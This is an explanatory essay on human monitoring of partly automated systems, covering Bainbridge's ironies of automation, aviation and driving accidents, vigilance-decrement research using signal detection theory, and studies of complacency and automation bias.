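# Human monitoring and takeover in partly automated systems, and whether to automate something because it can be automated

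## What partial automation leaves for people to do

In partial automation, a machine performs a task continuously while a person watches it and stays ready to act. Airline pilots work this way with an autopilot, as do drivers whose cars steer and keep their distance on a motorway. Operators in chemical plants and power stations have worked this way for decades, and people who supervise AI software agents now do too. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long doubted that people can do the job this leaves them. Those doubts bear on whether designers and buyers should automate a task simply because a machine can do it.

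*Automation* (2003), part of a US Federal Aviation Administration design standard, defines automation as a device independently carrying out a function that a person used to perform. An autopilot that holds altitude fits this definition, as does adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a gap to the vehicle ahead. In partial automation, the person who used to perform the function is usually still present.

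Monitoring means watching an automated process to notice when it fails or meets a situation it cannot handle. For example, a pilot on approach compares the airspeed on her instruments with the speed she selected. The usual vocabulary for cars comes from SAE International's engineering standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). One of its examples of monitoring is a driver who checks that adaptive cruise control is keeping a proper gap to the car in front through a curve.

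An automation failure is any case where the machine does the wrong thing, whether because it is broken or because it is operating outside its design limits. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, describes cockpit cases of both. On a Boeing 737 approaching Amsterdam in 2009, the autothrottle, which sets engine power to hold a chosen speed, malfunctioned. The speed fell from the 144 knots the pilots had selected to 107, too slow to stay in the air, and nine people died. On a Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to San Francisco, the autopilot was working. One of the four engines lost power, the uneven thrust pulled the nose to one side, and the autopilot steered increasingly hard against the pull until it reached its limit. By Strauch's account, it then sounded an alert and disengaged, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive from which the crew only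 just recovered.

Cars fail in the same two ways. A broken camera can stop a lane-keeping system from detecting the lane markings, or a working cruise control can fail to keep its distance from the car ahead in a bend. SAE International uses the term "system failure" only for malfunctions like the broken camera, not for brief lapses caused by a driver-support system's inherent design limits. Engineers need this distinction to decide what to repair, but it makes no difference to a driver who is closing on the car ahead.

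Some failures are silent, meaning that the machine does not announce them. An everyday example is cruise control that drifts too close to the car ahead in a curve, which SAE International expects the driver to notice without an alert. In 2013, a Boeing 777 crashed on approach to San Francisco after its autothrottle had entered a mode in which it no longer controlled airspeed. Nothing had broken, and Boeing had not told its customers that the mode change could happen. The only sign was a small visual cue with no sound, which appeared while the pilots were busy with their flight path.

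Takeover is the person's return from monitoring to direct control, as when the 747 crew took over during a dive or when a driver sees the gap closing and brakes.

### From operator to supervisor

When a machine takes on the continuous part of a person's job, the job changes in kind. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* compares the person to someone who works through a talented assistant. She has to estimate the current situation before she can decide whether to help, so monitoring becomes her main task. She also plans the work, sets the machine up, diagnoses problems and learns from what happened. Direct control used to be the whole job, but now she intervenes only occasionally.

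SAE International sorts driving systems into six levels by how they divide the work between the driver and the system. The fallback is whoever must resume driving, or bring the car to a safe stop, when the system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for.

| Level | Name | What the machine does continuously | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Nothing | Driver | Driver |
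| 1 | Driver assistance | Steering or speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steering and speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | All driving, under set conditions | Machine | A person, on request |
| 4 | High driving automation | All driving, under set conditions | Machine | Machine |
| 5 | Full driving automation | All driving, wherever a typical driver could manage | Machine | Machine |

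SAE International calls only Level 2 "partial" automation, but Level 1 is also partial in the wider sense, since the driver must watch the system at both levels. Level 3 falls in between because the person may stop watching but must still be ready to take over. SAE International calls this readiness "receptivity" and illustrates it with a fire alarm, which people can hear and respond to without monitoring it. After a request to intervene, a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds.

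SAE International states explicitly that its levels describe expected roles. A driver who stops looking at the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver, even though she is neglecting it. A manufacturer can therefore place a car at Level 2 without any evidence that drivers do what Level 2 requires of them. The scheme is still the prevalent one. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how car users, manufacturers and policymakers use it. They found a gap between the clarity it offers and what these groups understand, but also concluded that a clearly better scheme is hard to devise.

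### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known statement of the problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), whose title Strauch borrowed. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. By an irony she meant a combination of circumstances that leads to the direct opposite of what one would expect.

Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks of the operator as unreliable and inefficient will try to remove the operator from the system. But designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating trouble, and they cannot automate everything. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not think how to automate, which she calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks", rather than with tasks chosen because people are good at them.

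Under partial automation, the operator must monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

Taking over from an automated system requires practised skill. Experienced process operators can move a plant smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice. She may also be unable to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from her own clumsy correction. Knowledge of how the plant works also depends on practice, because people build it up by applying it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire.

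To take over, a person also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A monitor who must act at once has no time for this. Strauch gives the example of a cruise ship whose captain and staff captain entered the wrong sea state into the navigation system, raised the steering limit to silence the alarms that followed, and then left the bridge. The second mate did not know about these settings. When the ship began to turn more and more sharply, he switched off the automatic system and steered by hand, as operators learn to do in unfamiliar situations. His corrections made the swings larger, and the ship heeled to 24 degrees, injuring 298 people.

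Bainbridge argues that monitoring, the other task left to people, is harder than it looks. After about half an hour, people can no longer effectively watch a display on which almost nothing happens, so she concludes that automatic alarms have to detect rare abnormalities. But then someone has to notice when the alarms are not working. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty is that the owners installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer decides faster than a person can and takes more factors into account, no person can verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement was too weak for the task to begin with, it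 is not clear what the operator would judge them by.

Automation takes away the easy parts of a job, leaving the harder ones to the person. By the time an operator has to take over, something has probably already gone wrong. She then needs to be more skilled and less loaded than average, but is likely to be neither. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

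She did not oppose automation. The response she recommended depended on how quickly a process could fail. If a process can be left for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If it fails somewhat faster, operators can use practised responses to gain time. Where failure takes only seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, however much it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. She also saw that a control system can hide a developing fault by correcting against it, as the 747's autopilot later did, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". The FAA similarly says that an automated system should inform its user when it fails or degrades.

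### How much of the argument is empirical

Part of Bainbridge's argument is close to logic, and no experiment could overturn it. If a machine handles only some situations and a person stays responsible for the rest, that person has to notice when the machine can't handle a situation and then deal with it. The claims that count against this arrangement are that people's skills fade under automation, that monitors lack a working picture of the process, and that people can't sustain attention to rare events. These claims could turn out to be false, or the effects could be real but too small to matter. Bainbridge's paper contains no experiment of her own and relies on other people's studies and the occasional anecdote, such as one about a plant where operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless management was present.

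The studies Bainbridge cited had mixed results. In one pair, people controlled a single variable better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the more complex setting of a cockpit simulator. She inferred that computer help is best used when workload is high.

The claim that automation leaves people the hard cases needs the most care, because a case can be hard for the machine and trivial for a person. SAE International gives the example of a driverless vehicle that stops for a large object in its lane, which a remote assistant identifies through the cameras as an empty bag. Adding power when airspeed drops is also elementary for an airline pilot. The Amsterdam crew needed to look at the airspeed sooner to save the aircraft, but they did not need rare skill. In cases like theirs, the difficulty is noticing the problem and responding in the time left. The monitor's job is still hard,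 but it calls for different remedies than a lack of expertise would.

Strauch, who helped investigate the 747 and cruise-ship accidents, concluded that the ironies were still unresolved after more than three decades and unlikely to be resolved soon. He expects the public and regulators to insist on a human operator as long as no developer can promise a system free of anomalies, which means the problems of having an operator will persist. He counts three airline accidents, in 1984, 2009 and 2013, in which pilots handed speed control to the automation and then failed to monitor the airspeed. The failure recurred even though the industry studies its accidents closely. He also found problems that Bainbridge had not described. Automation can hide a pilot's weak flying skills until the pilot needs them, and designers add functions faster than airlines train people to use them.

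Strauch's own figures, however, show fewer major accidents. Around 1983, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States. When he wrote, the country's most recent fatal airline jet accident was the one at San Francisco, four years earlier. He allows that this might be a statistical fluke but thinks the improvement is real, and he credits better equipment, procedures, oversight and training. The two findings are compatible, because people can be poor at rescuing a system that now needs rescue much less often. Even if every step of Bainbridge's argument is correct, it does not show that the automated system is more dangerous overall than the manual one it replaced.

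### Hits, misses and false alarms

Accident reports cannot show how well people monitor automated systems, because they mostly record cases where monitoring failed. A pilot who notices the airspeed dropping and adds power in time rarely appears in one. A fair measure has to include what the monitor does both when the machine fails and when it works.

When a person monitors a machine for failures, there are four possible outcomes. Detecting a failure is a hit, and not detecting one is a miss. Judging that a working machine has failed is a false alarm, as when a driver brakes because she wrongly thinks the cruise control has not registered the car ahead. Leaving a working machine alone is a correct rejection. The same terms apply to automatic warnings.

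When failures are rare, even a good monitor can intervene unnecessarily most of the time. In an invented example, a machine fails on 10 of 10,000 trips. The person monitoring it detects 9 of the 10 failures and wrongly steps in on 1 in 100 of the remaining trips, which produces about 100 false alarms. Her 90 percent hit rate is very good, but only about one in twelve of her interventions was needed. She could reduce the false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but then she would miss more failures. People sometimes silence a warning system that is usually wrong, which stops the false alarms but also the real ones. Strauch cites a 1987 passenger train accident that killed 16 people, which investigators traced to operators who had silenced an alarm.

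After a hit, the person still has to correct the failure. When an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, alarms sounded almost immediately in the control room in Edmonton. The operators took them for a harmless break in the flow and twice ran the pumps to clear it, which pushed more oil out through the rupture. They learned what had happened more than 17 hours later, from an employee at the site. The pipe had failed, not the automation, but people can also notice that an automated system has gone wrong and not correct it in time. The catch rate, the share of automation failures that a person both notices and corrects in time, can therefore be much lower than the hit rate.

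## Why people miss rare signals

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for the blips of German submarines. Although they had long training and every reason to try hard, they missed more blips the longer a patrol lasted. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. He found that people become less likely to detect rare signals the longer they keep watch, an effect now called the vigilance decrement.

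*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes the test Mackworth built. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white surface in equal steps, one per second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 movements, and the person watching had to report each skip. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

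Detection fell after the first half-hour and stayed low, but people who had taken the break recovered completely. Another group watched for two hours, waiting for a telephone message that came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made their performance worse overall, but detection rose sharply once it came. A further group had a second display, which showed an aircraft entering a danger zone after an hour, and instructions to expect more signals then, but this made no difference. The call may therefore have helped by interrupting the watch, regardless of what the caller said.

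The US National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of the research for tank crews, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour of a two-hour session, then more slowly. Shalev calls the decline drastic, but these figures are less dramatic. In later experiments by other researchers, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

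A decrement is a change over time, so it doesn't show how well people detected signals at the start. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces results from three laboratories that each showed people about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection began near 85 percent and ended near 75. In the other two, it began at about 67 and 72 percent and ended slightly above 50. People in the laboratory with the lowest starting point missed a third of the signals even when they were fresh. Rest breaks might have prevented their later loss of about 15 percentage points, but could not have prevented the misses at the start.

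### Poorer perception or greater caution

A person who reports fewer signals may have become worse at perceiving them or less willing to report them when in doubt. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, separates these explanations by counting false alarms as well as hits.

The theory assumes that every event gives the watcher some amount of evidence for a signal. Real signals give more evidence on average than ordinary events do, but both vary, so the weakest signals look like ordinary events. The watcher reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff, called the response criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average signal and the average ordinary event, measured in standard deviations. If both kinds of evidence follow bell curves of equal width, then

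d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion to a position on a standard bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 90 percent becomes 1.28 and 10 percent becomes −1.28. On the same scale, the criterion can be measured by how far it lies above the average ordinary event, which is −z(false-alarm rate).

Suppose a watcher's hit rate falls from 90 to 70 percent during a shift. The table shows two ways this could happen, using invented numbers.

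| | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 1.28 |
| End, if false alarms stay constant | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 1.28 |
| End, if false alarms fall too | 70% | 2% | 2.58 | 2.05 |

When a monitor starts missing more signals, her false alarm rate can help explain why. If it stays at 10 percent, she has become worse at telling signals from ordinary events, and clearer signals would help. If it falls from 10 percent to 2 percent, she can tell them apart as well as before but wants stronger evidence before she reports one. Persuading her to report doubtful cases might then be enough.

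The first studies to make this distinction had conflicting results. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that watchers became more cautious, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that they became less sensitive. John Swets, one of the theory's developers, reviewed the evidence in 1977 and concluded that greater caution almost always explained at least part of the decline, and frequently all of it. When sensitivity fell significantly, it fell by about 20 percent.

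### When sensitivity falls

In a 1979 paper, the psychologist Raja Parasuraman sorted earlier experiments by the kind of task and found that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the watcher also had to compare each event with a standard held in memory. He called such comparisons successive. A driver makes one when judging whether the car has drifted closer to the lane edge than it was a minute ago. In a simultaneous comparison, the event itself contains everything the watcher needs, as when a pilot reads the airspeed next to the selected speed.

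Parasuraman then tested the idea with sounds, in an experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe. People listened for 45 minutes to either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. In the simultaneous task, they heard bursts of noise and picked out those that contained a tone. In the successive task, they heard tones and picked out those that were slightly louder than usual. They rated their confidence after every sound, which let him estimate sensitivity from several cutoffs instead of one. He doubled the number of signals at the faster rate so that each sound was equally likely to be a signal at both speeds.

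Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, so people probably became more cautious whatever the task. Sensitivity fell only for people who had to compare fast tones with a remembered one. In a second experiment, with flashing lights, hits also fell in all three tasks, but sensitivity fell only in the successive one.

Judi See and colleagues later published a meta-analysis of 42 studies from 1980 to 1992. They found some loss of sensitivity in the vast majority of 138 experimental conditions, including many that Parasuraman's rule would have excluded. Speed still mattered for successive judgements of physical features such as brightness, where the predicted loss was near zero at the slowest rates and large at the fastest. Klein and Feltmate also question whether memory explains the loss, since hearing nearly identical tones repeatedly may dull the response to them.

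### Parasuraman's "Human-Computer Monitoring"

In his 1987 paper on automated systems, "Human-Computer Monitoring", Parasuraman considered whether people lose vigilance in complex monitoring tasks as they do in simple laboratory ones, how a human monitor and a computer monitor should work together, and how the mental workload of monitoring relates to vigilance. Later writers also credit him with asking whether engineers should automate a function merely because they can.

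The first question was open because experiments on complex displays contradicted one another. In 1963, Harry Jerison had people watch three displays at once and found a steeper decline than with one display, beginning with the first signals. But Jack Adams and his colleagues used displays with 6 to 36 places where a signal could appear, and found little or no decline over several hours. Their participants still missed signals, and the National Academies review describes their overall performance as far from perfect. A system designer who looked only for a decline would have missed this problem.

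Making people think harder about each event did not reliably reduce or worsen the decline in signal detection. In experiments by Joel Warm and colleagues in 1984, people watched pairs of digits. When a signal was any pair differing by no more than one, detection fell over time. When the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14, detection rose, but other researchers could not reproduce the improvement.

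When a person and a computer both monitor a system, the second monitor adds more if the two miss different failures than if they miss the same ones.

Grier and colleagues (2003) argue that vigilance takes effort, contrary to the traditional view that watching for rare signals is tedious but undemanding. An engineer who held the traditional view could hand routine control to a machine and expect the operator to have plenty of attention left for monitoring. If Grier and colleagues are right, an operator whose hands are idle may still be working hard, and automation may replace one kind of work with another. According to the theory of underload, by contrast, too little work itself harms performance.

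The National Academies review cites Parasuraman's 1987 paper, along with work by the aviation researcher Earl Wiener, for the claim that monitoring can overwhelm the operators of automated systems "in some cases". The claim allows that this may not happen in well-designed systems. Parasuraman had pointed out in a 1986 work that instruments may take over detecting targets, but the old problems of vigilance return when those instruments malfunction or something unusual happens.

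### Competing explanations

According to resource depletion theory, which Parasuraman later helped develop, sustained attention uses up a limited mental capacity faster than a person can restore it. The theory fits the finding that detection is worse when events come faster, even if the chance that any one event is a signal stays the same. It also fits experiments in which people did worse when events came at irregular times and they had to watch continuously, without the brief rests that a regular rhythm allows. It explains less well why Mackworth's telephone call improved detection, since the call gave people little rest.

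Another view is that a watcher's capacity stays the same but her attention goes elsewhere. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley describe ways a watcher can lapse, including daydreaming, distraction and a few seconds of sleep. During a lapse, she is not evaluating the signal, so any response is a guess. Lapses become more common with time on task. Boredom is an obvious cause, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a faster stream of events should then help, and it usually hurts.

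A third explanation is that much of the decline comes from learning. People start out expecting more signals than there are, and become more reluctant to report one as they learn how rare signals are. In 1978, A. Craig analysed 30 published studies and found strong support for this. At first people reported more signals than there were, and then the number of reports fell towards the number of signals. In 1969, Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun had varied the share of signals from 2 to 36 percent of events, and found that the rates of both hits and false alarms were higher when signals were more common. If this explanation is right, a very reliable machine would make the person monitoring it reluctant to believe that it has failed.

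The dispute has recently centered on a measurement problem. In most vigilance experiments, people make almost no false alarms. Suppose a watcher sees 300 ordinary events in each half of a session, and her true false-alarm rate falls from 0.3 to 0.03 percent. On average, she would go from about one false alarm to none, a change too small to measure reliably. Her hits would fall noticeably while her false alarms seemed to stay constant. This would look like the second row of the table above, even though she had only become more cautious.

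David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek made this argument in 2016 and tested it by asking people to report any four-legged animal in a stream of words. For one group, they added as many lures as targets, using animals that do not have four legs, to provoke more false alarms. When they compared only the targets with these lures, people had become more cautious but no less sensitive. The same data seemed to show a loss of sensitivity when they included all the ordinary words.

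Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, objected that the three researchers had misread earlier research and used an unconventional task. The same five critics then ran the word task with 130 people in a laboratory. In *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues, 2019), they report that they reproduced the original results when they used nonparametric and corrected measures. The result therefore seems sound, though it may not hold for other tasks.

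Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani proposed a more informative method in 2021. They varied the strength of the signal, instead of using just one, and plotted how often people reported each strength. If people become more cautious, the whole curve shifts towards stronger signals. If they become less sensitive, it flattens. If their attention lapses more often, they miss even unmistakable signals, so the top of the curve drops. Their first study found all three changes. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, applied the method to data from 553 people who had taken a different test. They found greater caution and more lapses, and the lapses accounted for what had looked like a loss of sensitivity.

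Later studies had similar results. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered replication, attributed most of the decrement to caution and lapses. The preprint *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports an experiment with 356 people. Its conditions, 40 trials a minute with signals hidden in visual noise, should have favoured a loss of sensitivity, but the data gave decisive evidence against one. The preprint also reanalysed an earlier finding of lost sensitivity and traced it to a poorly specified statistical model.

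These results count against the idea that watchers gradually lose the ability to tell signals from ordinary events. They count less against the idea that vigilance is tiring, because fatigue could also cause lapses. McCarley and Yamani worked on several of the key studies, so more work by other groups would help. Klein and Feltmate accept that low false-alarm rates can make sensitivity appear to fall when it hasn't, but they don't think this justifies ruling out real losses in every situation. They expect several causes to operate at once, in proportions that vary by task.

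### Do laboratory tasks exaggerate the problem?

A person in a typical vigilance experiment watches one dull display for a brief, faint signal that does not matter to her. But a plant operator has other work, colleagues and alarms, and the signal she needs may stay visible for a long time. If an aircraft's speed drops and stays low, a pilot who overlooks it at one glance can still see it at the next. Broadbent reviewed the research in 1971 and concluded that detection of persistent signals does not decline over time.

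Poor vigilance delays the detection of such signals. Researchers at the FAA discussed one experiment in the late 1970s in which detection slowed by about one second over a three-hour watch. The experimenters had concluded that this kind of slowing would not matter in most real systems. The FAA researchers contrasted this with a newer series of studies in which people watched a screen of 64 letters and numbers for additions and removals, and the decline seemed large enough that it might matter in practice. In another FAA experiment, 52 people watched a simulated radar screen with 16 targets for two hours, and they too became slower to notice changes.

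Whether a second's delay matters depends on the time budget, which is the time between the first sign of a failure and the point when it is too late to act. An extra second is trivial in a chemical plant where a problem takes several minutes to become serious, but a car at 108 kilometres an hour travels 30 metres in that second.

Gyles and colleagues used a task somewhat closer to reading instruments. People saw four three-digit readings at a time and judged whether they came from a normal set or a higher one. Over the session, people lapsed more often and became less inclined to guess that a signal was present, but they estimated the readings more precisely. These changes partly cancelled out, so observed performance changed only modestly. This supports the sceptics, with the large reservation that signals were not rare, appearing in one trial in five.

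Real failures are usually much rarer than the signals in laboratory experiments, so the experiments may understate the problem. Grier and colleagues report that signals make up 2 to 5 percent of events in most experiments and may be rarer in real settings. Even Mackworth's participants saw 36 skips an hour, while a driver may go weeks without seeing her lane-keeping system fail. If watchers adjust to how often signals occur, she should be more reluctant to react than anyone in a laboratory. Habits formed under one signal rate also persist. People who first practise with frequent signals detect more later, even after signals become rare. Ordinary use of a reliable machine gives people practice with rare signals instead.

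Direct evidence from workplaces is harder to interpret, because often no one knows how many signals people missed. Swets counted about 30 applications of signal detection theory to vigilance in the years before his 1977 review, and about half were industrial. They supported the same general conclusion as the laboratory work, that people become more cautious with time. But the methods that measure sensitivity best can make a task less realistic. Researchers may ask for a confidence rating after every event or add lures to provoke false alarms, and neither happens on an ordinary watch. Jerison objected to this in the 1970s. He thought that the scarcity of false alarms was a fact about vigilance, and that provoking more of them might remove what researchers wanted to study.

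The vigilance decrement is also a poor explanation for some well-known failures of monitoring. In the Boeing 777 crash at San Francisco, for example, busy pilots had only a small visual cue to warn them. Even a fresh pilot could miss a cue like that, particularly one who had rarely seen the autothrottle do anything unexpected.

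## Relying too much on a machine that usually works

A pilot who has seen an autothrottle hold the right speed on a thousand approaches has good reason to expect it to do so on the next one. She may then look at the airspeed less often and attend to something else. This is complacency if she checks the autothrottle less than its real failure rate warrants. A related problem is automation bias, which means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of looking for information oneself.

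In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley grouped both problems under "misuse" of automation, which they defined as overreliance that leads to monitoring failures or biased decisions. The terms for these two problems don't cover every case in which a person misses a machine's failure. The table compares them with three other terms that people often confuse with them.

| Term | What it is | What would distinguish it |
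|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Detection of rare signals falls as time on watch goes on | A rest break restores detection, though the machine's record has not changed |
| Complacency | A person checks less than the failure rate warrants | Her checks are too far apart, even when she is fresh |
| Automation bias | A machine's advice or silence replaces her own search | She decides differently from someone with the same instruments and no aid |
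| Trust | An attitude: she expects the machine to do its job | It shows in what she says about the machine, whether or not she checks it |
| Distraction | Something else takes her attention | She would have looked away from an unreliable machine too |

Trust and complacency can each occur without the other. A pilot can trust an autopilot completely and still check it every minute because her airline requires it. Another may doubt the autopilot but be too busy to check it.

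### Steady and changing reliability

People in aviation used the word "complacency" long before anyone had tested the idea. *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA review (Wiener and Curry, 1980), quotes a letter from an airline's flight training manager. He had noticed "inactivity or complacency" in good first officers who had spent as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated Lockheed L-1011 and then moved to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains. The airline doubled their en-route training time. But we can't tell from the letter whether these pilots had stopped checking or were out of practice.

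Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Their 40 participants used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, participants had to keep a drifting marker on a target by hand, pump fuel between tanks to hold the levels steady, and watch a set of engine gauges, all at the same time. An automatic routine detected and corrected engine malfunctions, and participants had to step in when it missed one.

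The experimenters varied how often the routine missed malfunctions. It caught 14 of every 16 at the high setting and 9 of 16 at the low setting. The setting stayed constant for some people and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. People with the alternating routine caught about 82 percent of the malfunctions that it missed, while people with a constant one caught about 33 percent. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes.

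The average failure rate can't explain this gap, because it was the same for the constant and alternating arrangements. The constant conditions included both the good routine and the poor one, and the alternating routine spent half its time at each setting. Only the alternating routine changed its behaviour, and a person has a reason to keep looking at a routine that gets noticeably worse every so often.

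In a second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch. They detected the failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the automation's reliability changed. This is the best evidence that complacency is not just the vigilance decrement, which appears in people who have nothing to do but watch. In the 1993 experiments, people missed failures when other work competed for their attention. People still monitored poorly when Indramani Singh and colleagues later moved the gauges from the side of the screen to the centre, so the gauges' position does not fully explain the problem.

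The failures in these experiments were frequent, between 12 and 42 an hour. In 1996, Robert Molloy and Parasuraman tested people with a routine that failed only once in a half-hour session. Some people only monitored the routine, and others also did the tracking and fuel tasks. Fewer people noticed the failure when they had the extra tasks, and fewer noticed it when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten.

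The effect of task load agrees with the 1993 result. The effect of time is harder to interpret. Someone whose first failure comes after 25 minutes has been on watch for longer, but she has also seen 25 minutes of faultless operation, which gives her a better reason to stop looking. The vigilance decrement and complacency both predict that she will miss it. Because the design makes failures as rare as they are in practice, it yields only one hit or miss per person, so it can't show whether the late group perceived the failure less well or needed more convincing.

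### Acting on advice, and on silence

Around the same time, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka were studying automated aids that tell a person what is happening or what to do. Someone using such an aid makes an omission error if she fails to respond to a problem because the aid did not point it out, and a commission error if she follows the aid's advice even though other information available to her shows that it is wrong.

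In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, students flew a simplified simulator. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions, and half had only the gauges. Everyone with the aid knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect. On events the aid failed to announce, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students with only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the time.

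The comparison group makes this result persuasive. Everyone had the same gauges, and nearly everyone without an aid read them correctly, so the events were not hard to detect. But the participants were students in a laboratory, with no pilot training and nothing at stake.

An earlier study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator with modern automated displays. The pilots missed about 55 percent of the automation failures that they could have found by checking their instruments. Every pilot who received a false warning of an engine fire shut the engine down, although the engine's other indications did not support the warning. In questionnaires, pilots had said they would want more evidence than a warning message before doing this. Afterwards, many of them remembered seeing other signs of fire, which the simulator had never shown. The study had no comparison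 group without the automation, so it can't show how many failures the pilots would have missed anyway.

Following a false warning isn't always a sign of bias. Wiener and Curry describe a Texas International DC-9 taking off from Denver. At about 150 knots, as the nose was due to lift, the control column began to shake, which is a stall warning, meaning that the wings are about to lose lift. Airspeed and pitch were normal. The crew abandoned the take-off and ran off the end of the runway, badly damaging the aircraft and injuring some passengers. Both pilots had seen false stall warnings on take-off before, and by the definition above, they made a commission error. But they had a split second to decide, and if the warning had been real, continuing could have killed everyone on board. Wiener and Curry thought the crew probably had little choice but to believe it. To call such a decision biased,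 one has to show that the machine was wrong, that the person had time to look for other evidence, and that an unaided person would have used it.

Mosier and Skitka's explanation was that people use an aid as a shortcut. Reading one message takes almost no effort compared with reading six gauges and combining them, and the message is usually right. People may also treat a computer as an authority, or make less effort because the machine does part of the work, as people sometimes do in groups.

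### An explanation based on attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap and that attention plays the central role in both. In their account, a person with several tasks shifts her attention away from one that appears to be running well without her. If nothing goes wrong, she has saved effort, which encourages her to give it even less attention next time. Noticing a failure has the opposite effect, but this happens less often when the machine is more reliable.

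An inattentive person may not look at the instruments, or may look at them without taking in what they show. Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman recorded the eye movements of air traffic controllers who had an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid failed to predict a conflict, the controllers who missed it had looked at the radar display less. By contrast, in experiments by Dietrich Manzey's group, some people called up all the readings they needed to see that a diagnosis was wrong, but accepted it anyway.

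The second finding matters for measuring complacency because a researcher who only counted where people looked would classify those participants as careful. It also makes the two terms harder to distinguish, since a person who looks without taking anything in has not really checked.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. They also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Some training may still help, and letting people experience failures seems to work better than telling them that failures happen.

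The attentional account explains why other tasks matter so much. It also fits the 1993 result, because a routine that changes every ten minutes keeps drawing attention back. Its weakness is that it can explain almost any outcome, since inattention can mean either that people weren't looking when a failure occurred or that they were looking and didn't notice it. To test the theory, researchers need to predict who will miss which failures, using evidence other than the misses themselves.

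### When rarely checking is reasonable

The psychologist Neville Moray objected that missed failures don't by themselves show complacency. Checking takes time and attention that a person could use for something else, so a machine that seldom fails should be checked seldom. Even someone who checks at the best possible rate will miss some failures. Moray argued, first with Toshiyuki Inagaki in 2000 and then alone, that researchers must first work out the best rate. In his terms, checking less often than that is complacent, checking more often is sceptical, and checking at about the best rate is "eutactic".

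A simple model illustrates his point. Suppose a person checks a machine every T hours, and each check costs her an amount c. The machine fails λ times an hour on average, and each failure costs k for every hour it goes unnoticed. A failure waits T/2 hours on average until the next check, so

cost per hour = c/T + kλT/2

The first term falls as checks become rarer and the second rises. The total is lowest when

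T = √(2c / kλ)

If each check counts as a loss of 1 unit, an unnoticed failure as a loss of 2 units a second, and the machine fails once in 100 hours, an operator should check it every 10 minutes. If engineers make the machine a hundred times more reliable, she should check every 100 minutes. But if some failures become irreversible after one minute, an operator who checks every 10 minutes will catch only one in ten of those in time. When she misses one, an accident investigator will find that she hadn't looked at her instruments for some time.

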